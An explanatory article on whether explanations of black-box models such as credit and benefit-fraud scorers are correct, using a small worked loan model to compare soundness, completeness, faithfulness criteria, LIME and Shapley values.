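# Correctness of explanations: whether an explanation of a black-box model is true to what the model does

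## Black-box models and the explanations given for them

An explanation of an AI model is correct when its claims about the model are true. Banks, welfare agencies and courts act on the outputs of models whose reasoning nobody can read directly. Explainable AI develops methods that give reasons for those outputs, but the reasons can be clear and convincing and still misdescribe the model. Many papers call correctness "faithfulness" or "soundness". In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, a review of 361 papers, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) summarize it as "nothing but the truth". Correctness matters most when somebody uses an explanation as evidence, for instance to find out whether a lender's model rejects applicants because of their race.

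### What a predictive model does

A predictive model is a function that takes a record of features, such as a person's income, debts and address, and returns either a class ("approve" or "refuse") or a score that someone compares with a threshold. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, write this as b(x) = ŷ, where x is the record, b the model and ŷ the predicted outcome. A learning algorithm usually derives b from past records with known outcomes, so whatever those records contain, including old prejudice, can pass into the model.

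An invented loan model, small enough to check by hand, has three yes/no features: low income, high debt and a flagged postcode, meaning an area the lender has marked as risky. Low income adds 1 to the risk score, high debt adds 2, and the combination of high debt and a flagged postcode adds a further 4. The lender refuses credit when the score is above 3. The three features give eight possible kinds of applicant.

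| Low income | High debt | Flagged postcode | Risk score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0 | approve |
| yes | no | no | 1 | approve |
| no | yes | no | 2 | approve |
| no | no | yes | 0 | approve |
| yes | yes | no | 1 + 2 = 3 | approve |
| yes | no | yes | 1 | approve |
| no | yes | yes | 2 + 4 = 6 | refuse |
| yes | yes | yes | 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 | refuse |

The lender refuses exactly those applicants who have both high debt and a flagged postcode. Low income always adds one point, but it never changes an applicant's outcome. The applicant in the last row has all three features, scores 7 and is refused. To see what a feature contributed to her case, one can "remove" it by setting it to "no" and recomputing the score.

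### What makes a model a black box

Anyone who has the loan model's formula can see how it works. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) says a model can be a black box either because its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps the function secret.

A system can be opaque because its operator deliberately keeps it secret. When journalists complained that Sweden's social insurance agency had not been open about how its system worked, the agency answered that revealing the specifics could help people "bypass detection", Computer Weekly reported. Publishing the details would end that kind of opacity, but it would do little for a deep neural network, where thousands or billions of parameters interact in non-linear ways and even the developers cannot trace an output back to a readable pattern in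 the inputs. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) places systems on a spectrum from readable to opaque, with expert inspection becoming infeasible as complexity grows.

Firms that buy their models from outside suppliers may face both obstacles. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, cites a British survey in which half of the responding financial firms only partly understood the AI they used, because third parties had supplied it.

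Outsiders who can query a secret model freely may still learn a lot about it. They can work out the loan model's behaviour completely with eight queries. But a model with thirty yes/no features has more than a billion possible inputs, and many outsiders cannot choose their queries at all. They have only a fixed set of past decisions, and may not even know which features the model uses.

Guidotti and colleagues see no need for an explanation when nothing important depends on the output, as when a program sorts photographs into those with cats and those without. The need arises when somebody acts on the output. They describe a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, a flaw that a good score on similar photographs would have hidden. They also report a study of 500,000 credit records in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least fifty points across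 the three big US credit bureaus. Someone refused credit because of one of those scores has some reason to ask what it was based on. Financial supervisors also want explanations because, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out, they can hardly hold a firm to account for results that nobody understands, and discrimination against customers may go unnoticed.

### The kinds of explanation

Nauta and colleagues define an explanation broadly, as a presentation in human terms of some aspect of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour. Quite different things fit that description:

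- A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution, as when an insurer tells a driver that driving history accounted for 40% of the premium, vehicle type for 30% and location for 20%.
- A rationale names the features that count as the reasons, without numbers: "high debt and flagged postcode".
- A rule adds a claim about other people: "if an applicant has high debt and a flagged postcode, the lender refuses".
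- A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate the outputs of a complex one, for example a one-question decision tree that refuses everybody from a flagged postcode and so matches the loan model in six rows of the table out of eight.
- A counterfactual describes a change that would have altered the outcome: "without the high debt, you would have got the loan".
- A language model's stated reasons are text that the model itself generates, such as "the applicant's debts are too large for her income"; reasoning text that comes before the answer goes by the name of chain of thought.

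The claims in these formats differ in strength, so they can be false in different ways. The rationale above concerns one applicant, whereas the rule is false if any applicant with high debt and a flagged postcode gets a loan. Attributions have a further difficulty because the four joint points in the loan model come from debt and postcode together, and any method that gives each feature its own number has to divide them by some convention.

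Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, such as the refusal in the last row. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all inputs. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) requires a global explanation to be valid for any instance. This is a demanding standard, and the one-question tree fails it in two rows. Most of the methods in the review by Nauta and colleagues explain single predictions, and feature attribution is the most common format. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues assign local explanations mainly to customers and global ones to developers, validators and regulators. The division is rough, since an auditor investigating a complaint also needs a true account of that one case.

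Most of these formats are usually post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model is trained. The alternative is a model that people can read directly. Guidotti and colleagues count decision trees, rules and linear models as readable, within limits. According to research cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, people can follow about seven rules or nodes, so a tree with thousands of branches is hardly readable in practice.

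Rudin wants high-stakes decisions to rest only on models that people can read directly. She argues that a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the black box everywhere could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader cannot tell which. This argument is strong against surrogate models but weaker against more modest claims. For example, "without the high debt, you would have got the loan" can be true of one applicant even though it does not reproduce the rest of the model.

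The dispute is also about accuracy. Rudin holds that complex models often predict no better than simple ones on structured data with meaningful features. Her main example is COMPAS, a secret commercial model that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and she finds it no more accurate than three rules about age and past crimes. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* attributes the spread of black boxes in government to their better performance, but says this advantage is mainly on high-dimensional or unstructured data such as images. Credit and benefit files are mostly tables, so Rudin's argument is strongest for decisions where a person is likely to demand a reason. Lenders and agencies still use black boxes for these decisions, and the people affected get only post hoc explanations.

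### Compliance decisions and their readers

A compliance decision is one that an organisation makes under a legal duty or to check whether others obey the law. Credit refusals count because the law in many places requires lenders to give reasons. Alerts about possible money laundering and flags for benefit fraud also count.

The French family-benefits agency, CNAF, runs a large system of the last sort. According to Amnesty International's *France* (2024), it gives every recipient of family and housing benefits a score between zero and one, and a higher score makes an investigation more likely. La Quadrature du Net, in *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), counts more than 13 million scores a month and lists low income, unemployment and disability benefits among the factors that raise a score. This is a litigant's account, since La Quadrature du Net is a party to a lawsuit against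 the system, but the group had obtained versions of the source code in 2023. Until then, recipients under investigation had no independent way to check any reason the agency might give.

People use the explanation of such a decision for different purposes. The person affected wants to know what to change or contest, and a false explanation points them to the wrong factor. A compliance officer uses it to decide whether to escalate an alert. If a model flags a payment for its unusual size but the explanation names the destination country, the officer may check the country, find nothing odd and close a case that needed further review. Auditors check whether the whole system is lawful, and a false explanation can lead them to certify reasoning that the law forbids. A regulator who relies on a false explanation may fail to act against a firm that is breaking the law, or penalise a firm for something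 its model does not do.

Designers tend to give these readers different formats. *XABPs* (2025), a paper on automated business processes, recommends simple natural language for a loan applicant and audit trails for compliance officers and auditors. For a system that blocks suspicious transactions, *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) proposes counterfactuals for customers who dispute a block, and a decision-tree surrogate, re-extracted weekly, for compliance audits and regulators. The tree is easy to file and read, but it only approximates the model, and the readers with the most power to intervene would be relying on it.

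That is an odd choice if *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) is right that people in forensic and compliance work demand the true reason for a decision. The paper advises "extreme caution" in using techniques that cannot readily provide it. These readers may also be the least demanding about presentation, since they have good reason to work through a difficult explanation.

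### Protected characteristics and proxies

Much of what auditors and regulators look for concerns protected characteristics, such as race, sex or religion, on which the law forbids discrimination. A model can discriminate without using any of them as a feature. In the 1970s and 1980s St George's Hospital Medical School in London screened applicants with a program that made no reference to ethnicity. Guidotti and colleagues report that it still lowered the interview chances of women and ethnic minorities because it used surnames and places of birth. A permitted feature that carries information about a protected characteristic is called a proxy, and location is a common one. In 2016 the software Amazon used to choose areas for free same-day delivery left out minority neighbourhoods in the US, often when every surrounding neighbourhood got the service.

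Correlated features can also lead people to accuse a model of using a feature it does not use. Rudin notes that most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race, and that both features correlate with race in the data. A surrogate could therefore predict the model's outputs fairly well with the rule that a person is high-risk "because they are black", though the model contains no such rule. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model with race as a feature to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Her objection does not affect ProPublica's other finding, that black people who did not reoffend had received high-risk scores twice as often as white people who did not, because that finding is about COMPAS's outputs.

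### Three reasons for one refusal

The loan applicant with all three features asks why the lender refused her. Suppose the lender may give one reason.

The explanation "short employment history" is false because the model has no such feature. But lenders do consider employment, so the explanation is plausible, and neither the applicant nor an auditor would have much reason to doubt it. The applicant might stay in her job for two years, apply again with the same debt and address, and be refused again.

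The explanation "high debt" is true, since without the debt her score would fall from 7 to 1, well within the range for approval. She can act on it by paying off the debt, and she would then get the loan. But it leaves out the effect of her flagged postcode. A person with the same income and the same debt in an unflagged postcode scores 3 and gets the loan today. An auditor who saw only "high debt" would take it for an ordinary lending criterion and not investigate further.

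"Flagged postcode" is also true. Without it, the score drops to 3, which the lender approves. This reason is less useful to the applicant, who would have to move house, and it is no more complete than the other, since her neighbours without high debt get their loans. But the auditor needs this one, because it raises the question of who lives in the flagged areas, and so whether the postcode is a proxy for race or religion.

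If a lender's model rejects an applicant because of their debt and postcode, an explanation that cites their employment history is incorrect. An explanation that cites only the debt or only the postcode is correct, so a lender that only has to give a true reason can pick the one that raises no questions.

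## What it means for an explanation to be correct

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) applies two terms from logic to explanations of software. In logic, a deductive system is sound if every statement it can derive is true, and complete if it can derive every true statement. An explanation is sound to the extent that each part of it is true of the system ("nothing but the truth"), and complete to the extent that it describes the whole system ("the whole truth"). It is less sound if it describes a simpler model than the one the system uses, and less complete if it describes only part of the system. For example, if a lender cites only an applicant's debt when debt was one of several factors in its decision, its explanation is sound but incomplete.

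### From a music recommender to twelve properties

Kulesza and colleagues studied how soundness and completeness each affect people's understanding of a system. They built a music recommender that found listeners with similar tastes, then used a hundred decision trees to choose songs. Seventeen people without a computing background listened to up to eight recommended songs and, after each one, told a researcher why they thought the system had picked it. Each person had paper explanations in one of four versions: high in both soundness and completeness, medium in both, high only in soundness, or high only in completeness. The most sound versions showed some of the actual trees. The least sound one replaced them with a tree that used a single feature of the song. To vary completeness, the researchers added or left out material such as an overview of the whole process.

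They scored each participant's understanding from 0 to 10 by subtracting incorrect statements about the recommender from correct ones. Three of the four best scores came from people whose explanations were both highly sound and highly complete. Participants with highly complete explanations mentioned song features correctly more often than the others (5.5 times on average against 4.3) and incorrectly less often (4.6 against 6.3). High soundness alone made almost no difference to either count, and people with sound but incomplete explanations had some of the worst scores. The researchers concluded that completeness was more important than soundness.

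This is weak evidence against soundness. Each version had only four or five readers, and the sound sheets were also the hardest to read, which may explain their poor results. Unsound explanations had a drawback too, since the three lowest trust ratings came from people with the one-feature tree, one of whom could not see why the explanations kept going back to loudness. But participants could hardly tell whether an explanation lacked soundness or completeness. Their ratings for the two differed by only 1.5 points on average, on a 21-point scale, and people with unsound but complete explanations rated them slightly more sound than complete.

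*Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) treated soundness and completeness as the two measures of a single property it called explanation fidelity. Nauta and colleagues later listed them as two of twelve properties and renamed soundness Correctness.

| Concerns | Property | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | The explanation is true of the model |
| Content | Completeness | It covers as much of the model as possible |
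| Content | Consistency | Identical inputs get identical explanations |
| Content | Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations |
| Content | Contrastivity | It shows why this outcome occurred and not another |
| Content | Covariate complexity | People can understand the features in it |
| Presentation | Compactness | It is short |
| Presentation | Composition | Its format and organisation are clear |
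| Presentation | Confidence | It includes a measure of certainty |
| User | Context | It suits the user's needs and expertise |
| User | Coherence | It agrees with prior knowledge and beliefs |
| User | Controllability | The user can correct or influence it |

The review also covers 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve large conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked reasonable, while 58% reported a quantitative evaluation and 22% reported a study with people. Researchers measured Correctness (whether an explanation is true of the model) less often than Coherence (whether it fits what people already believe) or agreement with the model's outputs.

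Twelve properties may be more than necessary, and Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) reduce them to four in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*: robustness, faithfulness, complexity and homogeneity. Homogeneity means that explanations are equally good for different groups of people. A lender's explanations would lack it if they were mostly true for men and mostly false for women. Subhash and colleagues also criticize the inconsistent vocabulary, since a property called robustness in one paper may be called stability or even fidelity in another.

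### What people confuse with correctness

An explanation's correctness does not depend on how accurate the model's predictions are. Suppose people in the flagged postcodes repay their loans as reliably as everyone else. The loan model then makes bad predictions about them, but "flagged postcode" is still a correct explanation of a refusal. Nauta and colleagues call an explanation's correctness its descriptive accuracy, as opposed to the model's predictive accuracy. An odd explanation may mean that the model relies on something odd or that the explanation method has failed, and nobody can tell which from the explanation alone.

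Agreement with expert opinion is no better as a guide. In the case of the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow, a zoologist asked for the relevant parts of the photograph would probably mark the animal's head. A false explanation that highlighted the head would then match the zoologist's answer better than a true one that highlighted the snow. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece about language-processing models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) reject evaluation against reference answers that people provide, because such answers reflect people's ideas of what the model ought to do. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2025) also see limits in comparing explanations with an ideal "ground truth", and propose a way of evaluating them without one.

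Jacovi and Goldberg are mainly concerned with plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is to people. They describe a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then produces similar text for a separate model's decisions. It learns to write what people find reasonable, but its training doesn't guarantee that the text matches the model's reasons. A judge might read such a text next to a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and take it for the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but false explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge's belief in it has legal consequences. Asking people to rate the explanation would not expose the error, because people who need an explanation don't understand the model well enough to judge whether it is correct.

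Checking whether people make better decisions with the explanations would not establish correctness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to rely on the model when the highlights looked sensible, and their results would improve, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its output. In a follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they argue that plausibility is better seen as an incentive of the explainer than as a property of the explanation. A lender answering a complaint, for example, has an incentive to give a plausible explanation.

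Completeness is harder to separate from correctness, partly because explanation formats give up some of one to gain more of the other. According to *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020), counterfactual methods generally put soundness first, while methods that summarise data into an attribution score give up some soundness to cover more cases. Adding the word "only" can also make an incomplete explanation false, and many readers will assume the "only" even when it isn't there. "We refused you because of your high debt" is true of the applicant with all three features, but "only because of your high debt" would be false, since an unflagged postcode would also have got her the loan.

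### Behaviour or reasoning

Researchers disagree about what a correct explanation has to match. Jacovi and Goldberg want it to represent the reasoning process behind the prediction, whereas Nauta and colleagues define Correctness by comparison with the black box's "true" behaviour.

Two models can give the same output for every input but compute it differently. Suppose a second lender uses a neural network that scores every kind of applicant exactly as the loan model does. Internally, the network labels everyone from a flagged postcode as a member of a religious minority, then adds four points to those who also have high debt. "The model penalised you for your presumed religion" is true of the network but false of the loan model. "Flagged postcode" correctly describes the behaviour of both, and no one could tell the two models apart by querying them.

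Many researchers avoid this problem by assuming that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the Model Assumption. If it were true, anyone could infer a model's reasoning from its behaviour, and a method that explained the two lenders' models differently would be unfaithful. The network with the religious label is a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg report that researchers rely on the assumption, without judging whether it is valid. They also find two other assumptions in the literature. One is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. The other is that the parts of an input contribute independently, which is false of debt and postcode in the loan model.

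An applicant who wants to know what to change needs only an accurate account of the model's behaviour, which is also the only kind of account that outsiders can check if they can only query the model. An investigator who suspects that a lender's model infers religion needs a claim about its internal workings, and access to them. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against assuming without evidence that a model is readable, even to someone with access. Many researchers treated attention weights (the numbers that set how strongly a language model draws on each word) as a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on that use.

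Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will ever be strictly faithful. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information, and for some inputs it will deviate from the model's reasoning. They propose measuring faithfulness by degrees and asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or group of inputs. This makes sense for a claim about many cases, which can hold for 95% of them. But an explanation that leaves out information can still be exactly true, as the counterfactual about the applicant's debt is.

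### Conditions for a sound explanation

*Correct Explanations and How to Define Them* (Singh, Cyras and colleagues, 2025) considers only a model's input-output behaviour. It defines explaining as sound if the model behaves as the explanations describe, and complete if the model's output on every input has an explanation. It formulates both properties separately for feature importance, counterfactuals and rules, with at least one metric for each combination of property and explanation type.

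What makes an explanation sound depends on its format. A counterfactual is sound if making the stated change alters the decision. In the loan model, removing the applicant's high debt alters it, but removing her low income does not. A rule is sound if every applicant who meets its conditions gets the stated outcome. "High debt and a flagged postcode lead to refusal" is sound, but "high debt leads to refusal" is not, because the two kinds of applicant with high debt and an unflagged postcode are not refused. An attribution is sound if its numbers correspond to what the model does when the features change. The four joint points make that correspondence harder to specify.

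*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) expresses the idea as two probabilities. Here f(x) is the model's decision on case x, e(x) is the explanation given for that decision, and x′ is another case drawn at random from those that occur in practice.

- Consistency is the probability that f(x′) = f(x), given that x′ received the same explanation as x.
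- Sufficiency is the probability that f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) also applies to x′, whatever explanation x′ received.

Their example is a model that recognises landscapes. If the model classifies one photograph as savannah and the explanation is "contains a zebra", sufficiency requires it to label every other photograph containing a zebra as savannah too, including one whose own explanation mentions a baobab tree. This "consistency" is largely unrelated to the property of the same name in the table of twelve.

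Suppose the lender gives "high debt" as the reason to everyone it refuses and to nobody else, and that all eight kinds of applicant are equally common. This explanation scores a perfect 1 for consistency, because everyone who receives it has the same outcome. Its sufficiency is 0.5, because four kinds of applicant have high debt and the lender refuses two of them. "High debt and a flagged postcode" would score 1 on both measures. An auditor who measured only consistency would not notice that the lender's explanation leaves out the postcode.

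Both numbers depend on who applies. If nine in ten applicants with high debt lived in flagged postcodes, the sufficiency of "high debt" would rise from 0.5 to 0.9 even though the model had not changed. Dasgupta and colleagues make the same point with an animal-recognition model, whose explanations can reasonably ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia. So a lender that tests its explanations in one region cannot assume the result holds in another.

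Subhash and colleagues offer a more practical reading for explanations that list features someone could change. The list should contain no false positives, so if a loan applicant acts on a listed feature, the output should change. "Low income" would be a false positive for the refused applicant, because without it her score falls only from 7 to 6 and the lender still refuses. A scientist who studies a model of protein interactions to make discoveries has different priorities. She can use her own knowledge to rule out a false positive, but a false negative could hide a discovery. An auditor starting an investigation is in a similar position, and may prefer a few false positives to a list that omits postcode. Before accusing the lender, the auditor has to apply the applicant's stricter standard.

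### Settling what an explanation claims

The explanation "high debt" is correct as a counterfactual and as a list judged only on false positives, but incorrect as a rule. Tests of correctness often conflict in this way. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because researchers assess it through proxies that rest on different assumptions.

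Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace the conflicts among criteria to the requirement of faithfulness. Faithfulness is a form of accuracy, and an explanation can be assessed for accuracy only if it makes a definite claim. The common formats leave that claim open. A rationale can mean that the decision depends on the named features, or that those features are enough to support it. An attribution can be read as predicting how the score changes when each feature changes, ranking the features, or identifying the few that matter most. They therefore call faithfulness an "incompletely specified relation" between a model and an explanation.

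The table gives five possible rationales for why the loan model refuses the applicant who scores 7. If the refusal depends on the features a rationale names, the model should approve her when those features are removed. If those features are enough for a refusal, the model should still refuse her when only they are left.

| Rationale | Named features removed | Only named features kept |
|---|---|---|
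| High debt | 1, approve | 2, approve |
| Flagged postcode | 3, approve | 0, approve |
| Low income | 6, refuse | 1, approve |
| High debt and low income | 0, approve | 3, approve |
| High debt and flagged postcode | 1, approve | 6, refuse |

Only the last rationale is true on both readings. "High debt" is true if it means that the refusal depended on the debt, but false if it means that the debt was enough for a refusal. "High debt and low income" passes the removal test even though income never changes anyone's outcome, because removing the debt alone reverses the refusal. An auditor would catch this only by reading the rationale as a claim about each feature separately.

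The two readings can rank the same two features in opposite orders. Removing the postcode lowers the score by 4 and removing low income lowers it by 1, so "flagged postcode" is the better reason if the claim is about dependence. Keeping only the postcode leaves a score of 0 and keeping only low income leaves a score of 1, so a measure of how much of the score remains would rank low income higher.

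Whether an attribution is correct also depends on what it is taken to claim. Suppose a method evenly splits the four points that debt and postcode contribute jointly, and assigns 4 to debt, 2 to postcode and 1 to income. These values are wrong as predictions of how much the score falls when one feature is removed, because removing debt lowers it by 6 and removing postcode lowers it by 4. But they rank the three features correctly and identify the two that matter most.

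Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published measures in a common form to show where they differ. Each measure specifies which altered inputs to compare with the original, what change in the score counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures disagree mostly because they complete the same incomplete requirement in different ways, rather than because they reflect rival ideas of faithfulness or measure one agreed quantity imperfectly. They conclude that the choice between these ways should depend on what the explanation is used for.

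The argument has limits. "Short employment history" is false of the loan model on every reading, so vagueness about what an explanation claims does not excuse invented reasons. The common form also admits only measures that work from the model's scores on chosen inputs. It cannot assess the claim that a network labels people by religion, and Shanklin and colleagues accept that a standard that could would be a rival idea of faithfulness. Their finding that the measures share one idea therefore depends partly on which measures they admitted, and it does not settle the dispute between behaviour and reasoning. Their argument covers only attributions and rationales, though counterfactuals seem to have the same problem. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes five types of counterfactual explanation, which fall under two basic forms, necessary reasons and sufficient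 reasons.

Knowing what an explanation will be used for may also not settle what it should claim, as an example from Shanklin and colleagues shows. In a credit model, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method that splits the joint effect equally assigns 2 to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the notice is meant to help applicants improve their records or find errors, this is a reason to rank factors by the effect of changing each one alone. But that ranking fails when a penalty applies to anyone with at least one of two problems and an applicant has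 both. Fixing only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes none of the penalty to either problem.

The lender still has to choose a claim, but can at least state it so that someone could check it: "If your debt had been low and everything else the same, your score would have been 1, and we would have approved the loan."

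## Explaining one decision: local approximations and Shapley values

Anyone can explain the loan model's decisions by working through eight rows of a table. A real credit model may have hundreds of features, so people usually rely on software to explain its decisions. The software queries the model many times and summarizes its outputs as one number per feature. The two best-known methods are LIME, which fits a simple model to the black box's outputs around one case, and SHAP, which divides one output among the features using a rule from game theory. Their results look alike but describe different things about the model.

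### LIME

A model that is too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply around a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) built LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) on this idea in *Why Should I Trust You?*. They accept that a short explanation can rarely be true of the whole model, but require it to be "locally faithful", meaning that it matches the model's behaviour near the case in question. The method has four steps:

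1. Make many altered copies of the case, for example by deleting words from a text or changing some of an applicant's features.
2. Query the black box for its output on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original case.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one, to the weighted outputs, and report its coefficients as the explanation.

LIME picks the simple model g that minimises Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), where f is the black box, z is an altered copy of the input, π(z) is the copy's weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps g short enough to read. The weight is usually exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original. The user chooses the width σ, which determines how quickly the weights fall with distance.

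LIME can find real faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on unseen messages. For one message, the explanation listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that its accuracy score did not reveal.

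The loan model shows what can go wrong. In the simplest version, all eight kinds of applicant count equally, without any closeness weights. The linear formula that fits their scores best is:

estimated score = −1 + 1 (if low income) + 4 (if high debt) + 2 (if flagged postcode)

| Low income | High debt | Flagged postcode | Model's score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0 | −1 |
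| yes | no | no | 1 | 0 |
| no | yes | no | 2 | 3 |
| no | no | yes | 0 | 1 |
| yes | yes | no | 3 | 4 |
| yes | no | yes | 1 | 2 |
| no | yes | yes | 6 | 5 |
| yes | yes | yes | 7 | 6 |

The formula is off by exactly one point on every input, on a scale that runs to 7. It implies that a flagged postcode adds two points to anyone's score, but for applicants with low debt it adds nothing. The formula also gets a decision wrong. It puts the applicant with low income, high debt and an unflagged postcode at 4, above the threshold for refusal, but the lender approves her. This error would mislead the refused applicant with all three features, because the formula implies that she would still be refused in an unflagged postcode, when in fact she would get the loan. No choice of coefficients can fix this, since a linear formula has no term for an effect that needs two features together.

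Weighting copies by their closeness to the applicant changes the coefficients. Suppose a copy's weight is divided by three for each feature that differs from hers. The best fit then has coefficients of 1 for low income, 5 for high debt and 3 for the postcode, with a constant of −2.25. As the width narrows further, the coefficients approach 1, 6 and 4, the amounts by which her score falls when each feature is removed on its own. These coefficients correctly describe single changes to her case, but they exaggerate the effect of the postcode on low-debt applicants even more. Two analysts could run LIME on the same refusal and report a postcode effect of 2 or of nearly 4, depending on the width, which the reader of the explanation may never see.

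Users also can't just choose the narrowest width. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) point out in *Explaining the Explainer* that LIME sorts numerical features into ranges, so with a very small width only copies in the same ranges as the original still count. Those copies all give the linear model the same inputs, so it can fit only a constant and drops every feature. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that a poor choice of width can make an important feature disappear even when the black box is linear. The error of the local fit also does not generally shrink to zero.

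*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), a second paper by the same researchers, analyses the default software for tables. Features that the model never uses get a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise, and for a linear model the coefficients are proportional to the true ones. But the explanation depends only on the range that each feature value falls into, so two applicants with almost the same income can get quite different explanations if a boundary lies between them. For models built from decision trees, the method also produces artefacts that can mislead, which is a drawback for credit because tree-based models remain strong competitors to neural networks on tabular data.

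Ribeiro and colleagues concede that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even near the case being explained. They suggest measuring how closely the linear formula matches the model's outputs on the sampled cases and showing the result to the user. In the loan example, the user would see an error of one point, but not which applicants the formula misdescribes.

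Another response is to change the format of the explanation. In *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) object that LIME generates its copies at random, without regard to how the outcomes are distributed among them. Their method, LORE, searches for similar cases on both sides of the decision and fits a small decision tree to them. A tree that splits first on debt and then on postcode reproduces all eight of the loan model's decisions. The linear format therefore causes the trouble for this model, and a local explanation in another format could be exactly right.

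### Shapley values

LIME's fitted formula predicts other applicants' scores, so it can be wrong about them. Subhash and colleagues note that a list of attributions does not by itself predict anything. It can be read as a more modest claim about how to divide the difference between two scores.

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for this kind of division, for players who win a sum together and have to share it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat features as the players and the model's output as the winnings, and call the result SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). The calculation starts with a reference input, such as an approved applicant who has none of the three risk features. It then replaces this applicant's features with the refused applicant's, one at a time, and records how much each change adds to the score. A feature's contribution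 can depend on the order of the changes, so its Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders.

The usual formula groups the orders by which features came earlier:

φ(i) = Σ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i. The term v(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features there are six orders.

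| Order of adding features | Low income adds | High debt adds | Flagged postcode adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, debt, postcode | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| income, postcode, debt | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| debt, income, postcode | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| debt, postcode, income | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| postcode, income, debt | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| postcode, debt, income | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| **Average** | **1** | **4** | **2** |

The four joint points go to whichever of debt and postcode comes later in the order. Each comes later in half the orders, so each gets two of the four points. The three values add up to the applicant's score of 7.

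Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. Local accuracy requires the values to add up to the model's output. Missingness requires a feature absent from the case to have a value of zero. Consistency requires that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its value does not fall. Together, these properties require the four joint points to be split evenly, but the proof doesn't show that an even split is what an applicant or an auditor needs to know.

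Lundberg and Lee also show that a linear fit like LIME's produces Shapley values if it uses a particular set of weights, different from LIME's usual ones. The unweighted fit happened to produce the same 1, 4 and 2 because no effect in the loan model needs all three features. However, its constant was −1, while the constant for the Shapley values is 0. Someone who misread the Shapley values as a scoring formula would get the right score for four of the eight kinds of applicant, including the one who scores 7, and overestimate the other four by two points.

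Calculating Shapley values exactly may require the model's output for every combination of features, which is impractical with more than a few dozen features. The software therefore usually approximates the values by sampling, so a SHAP report can also contain numerical error.

### The choice of reference input

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) point out in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that asking how far a feature is responsible for an output makes no sense until one specifies what the feature should have been instead. Different reference values give very different attributions for the same refusal.

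| Reference | Reference score | Low income | High debt | Flagged postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant with none of the three features | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Applicant with only a flagged postcode | 0 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Applicant with only high debt | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
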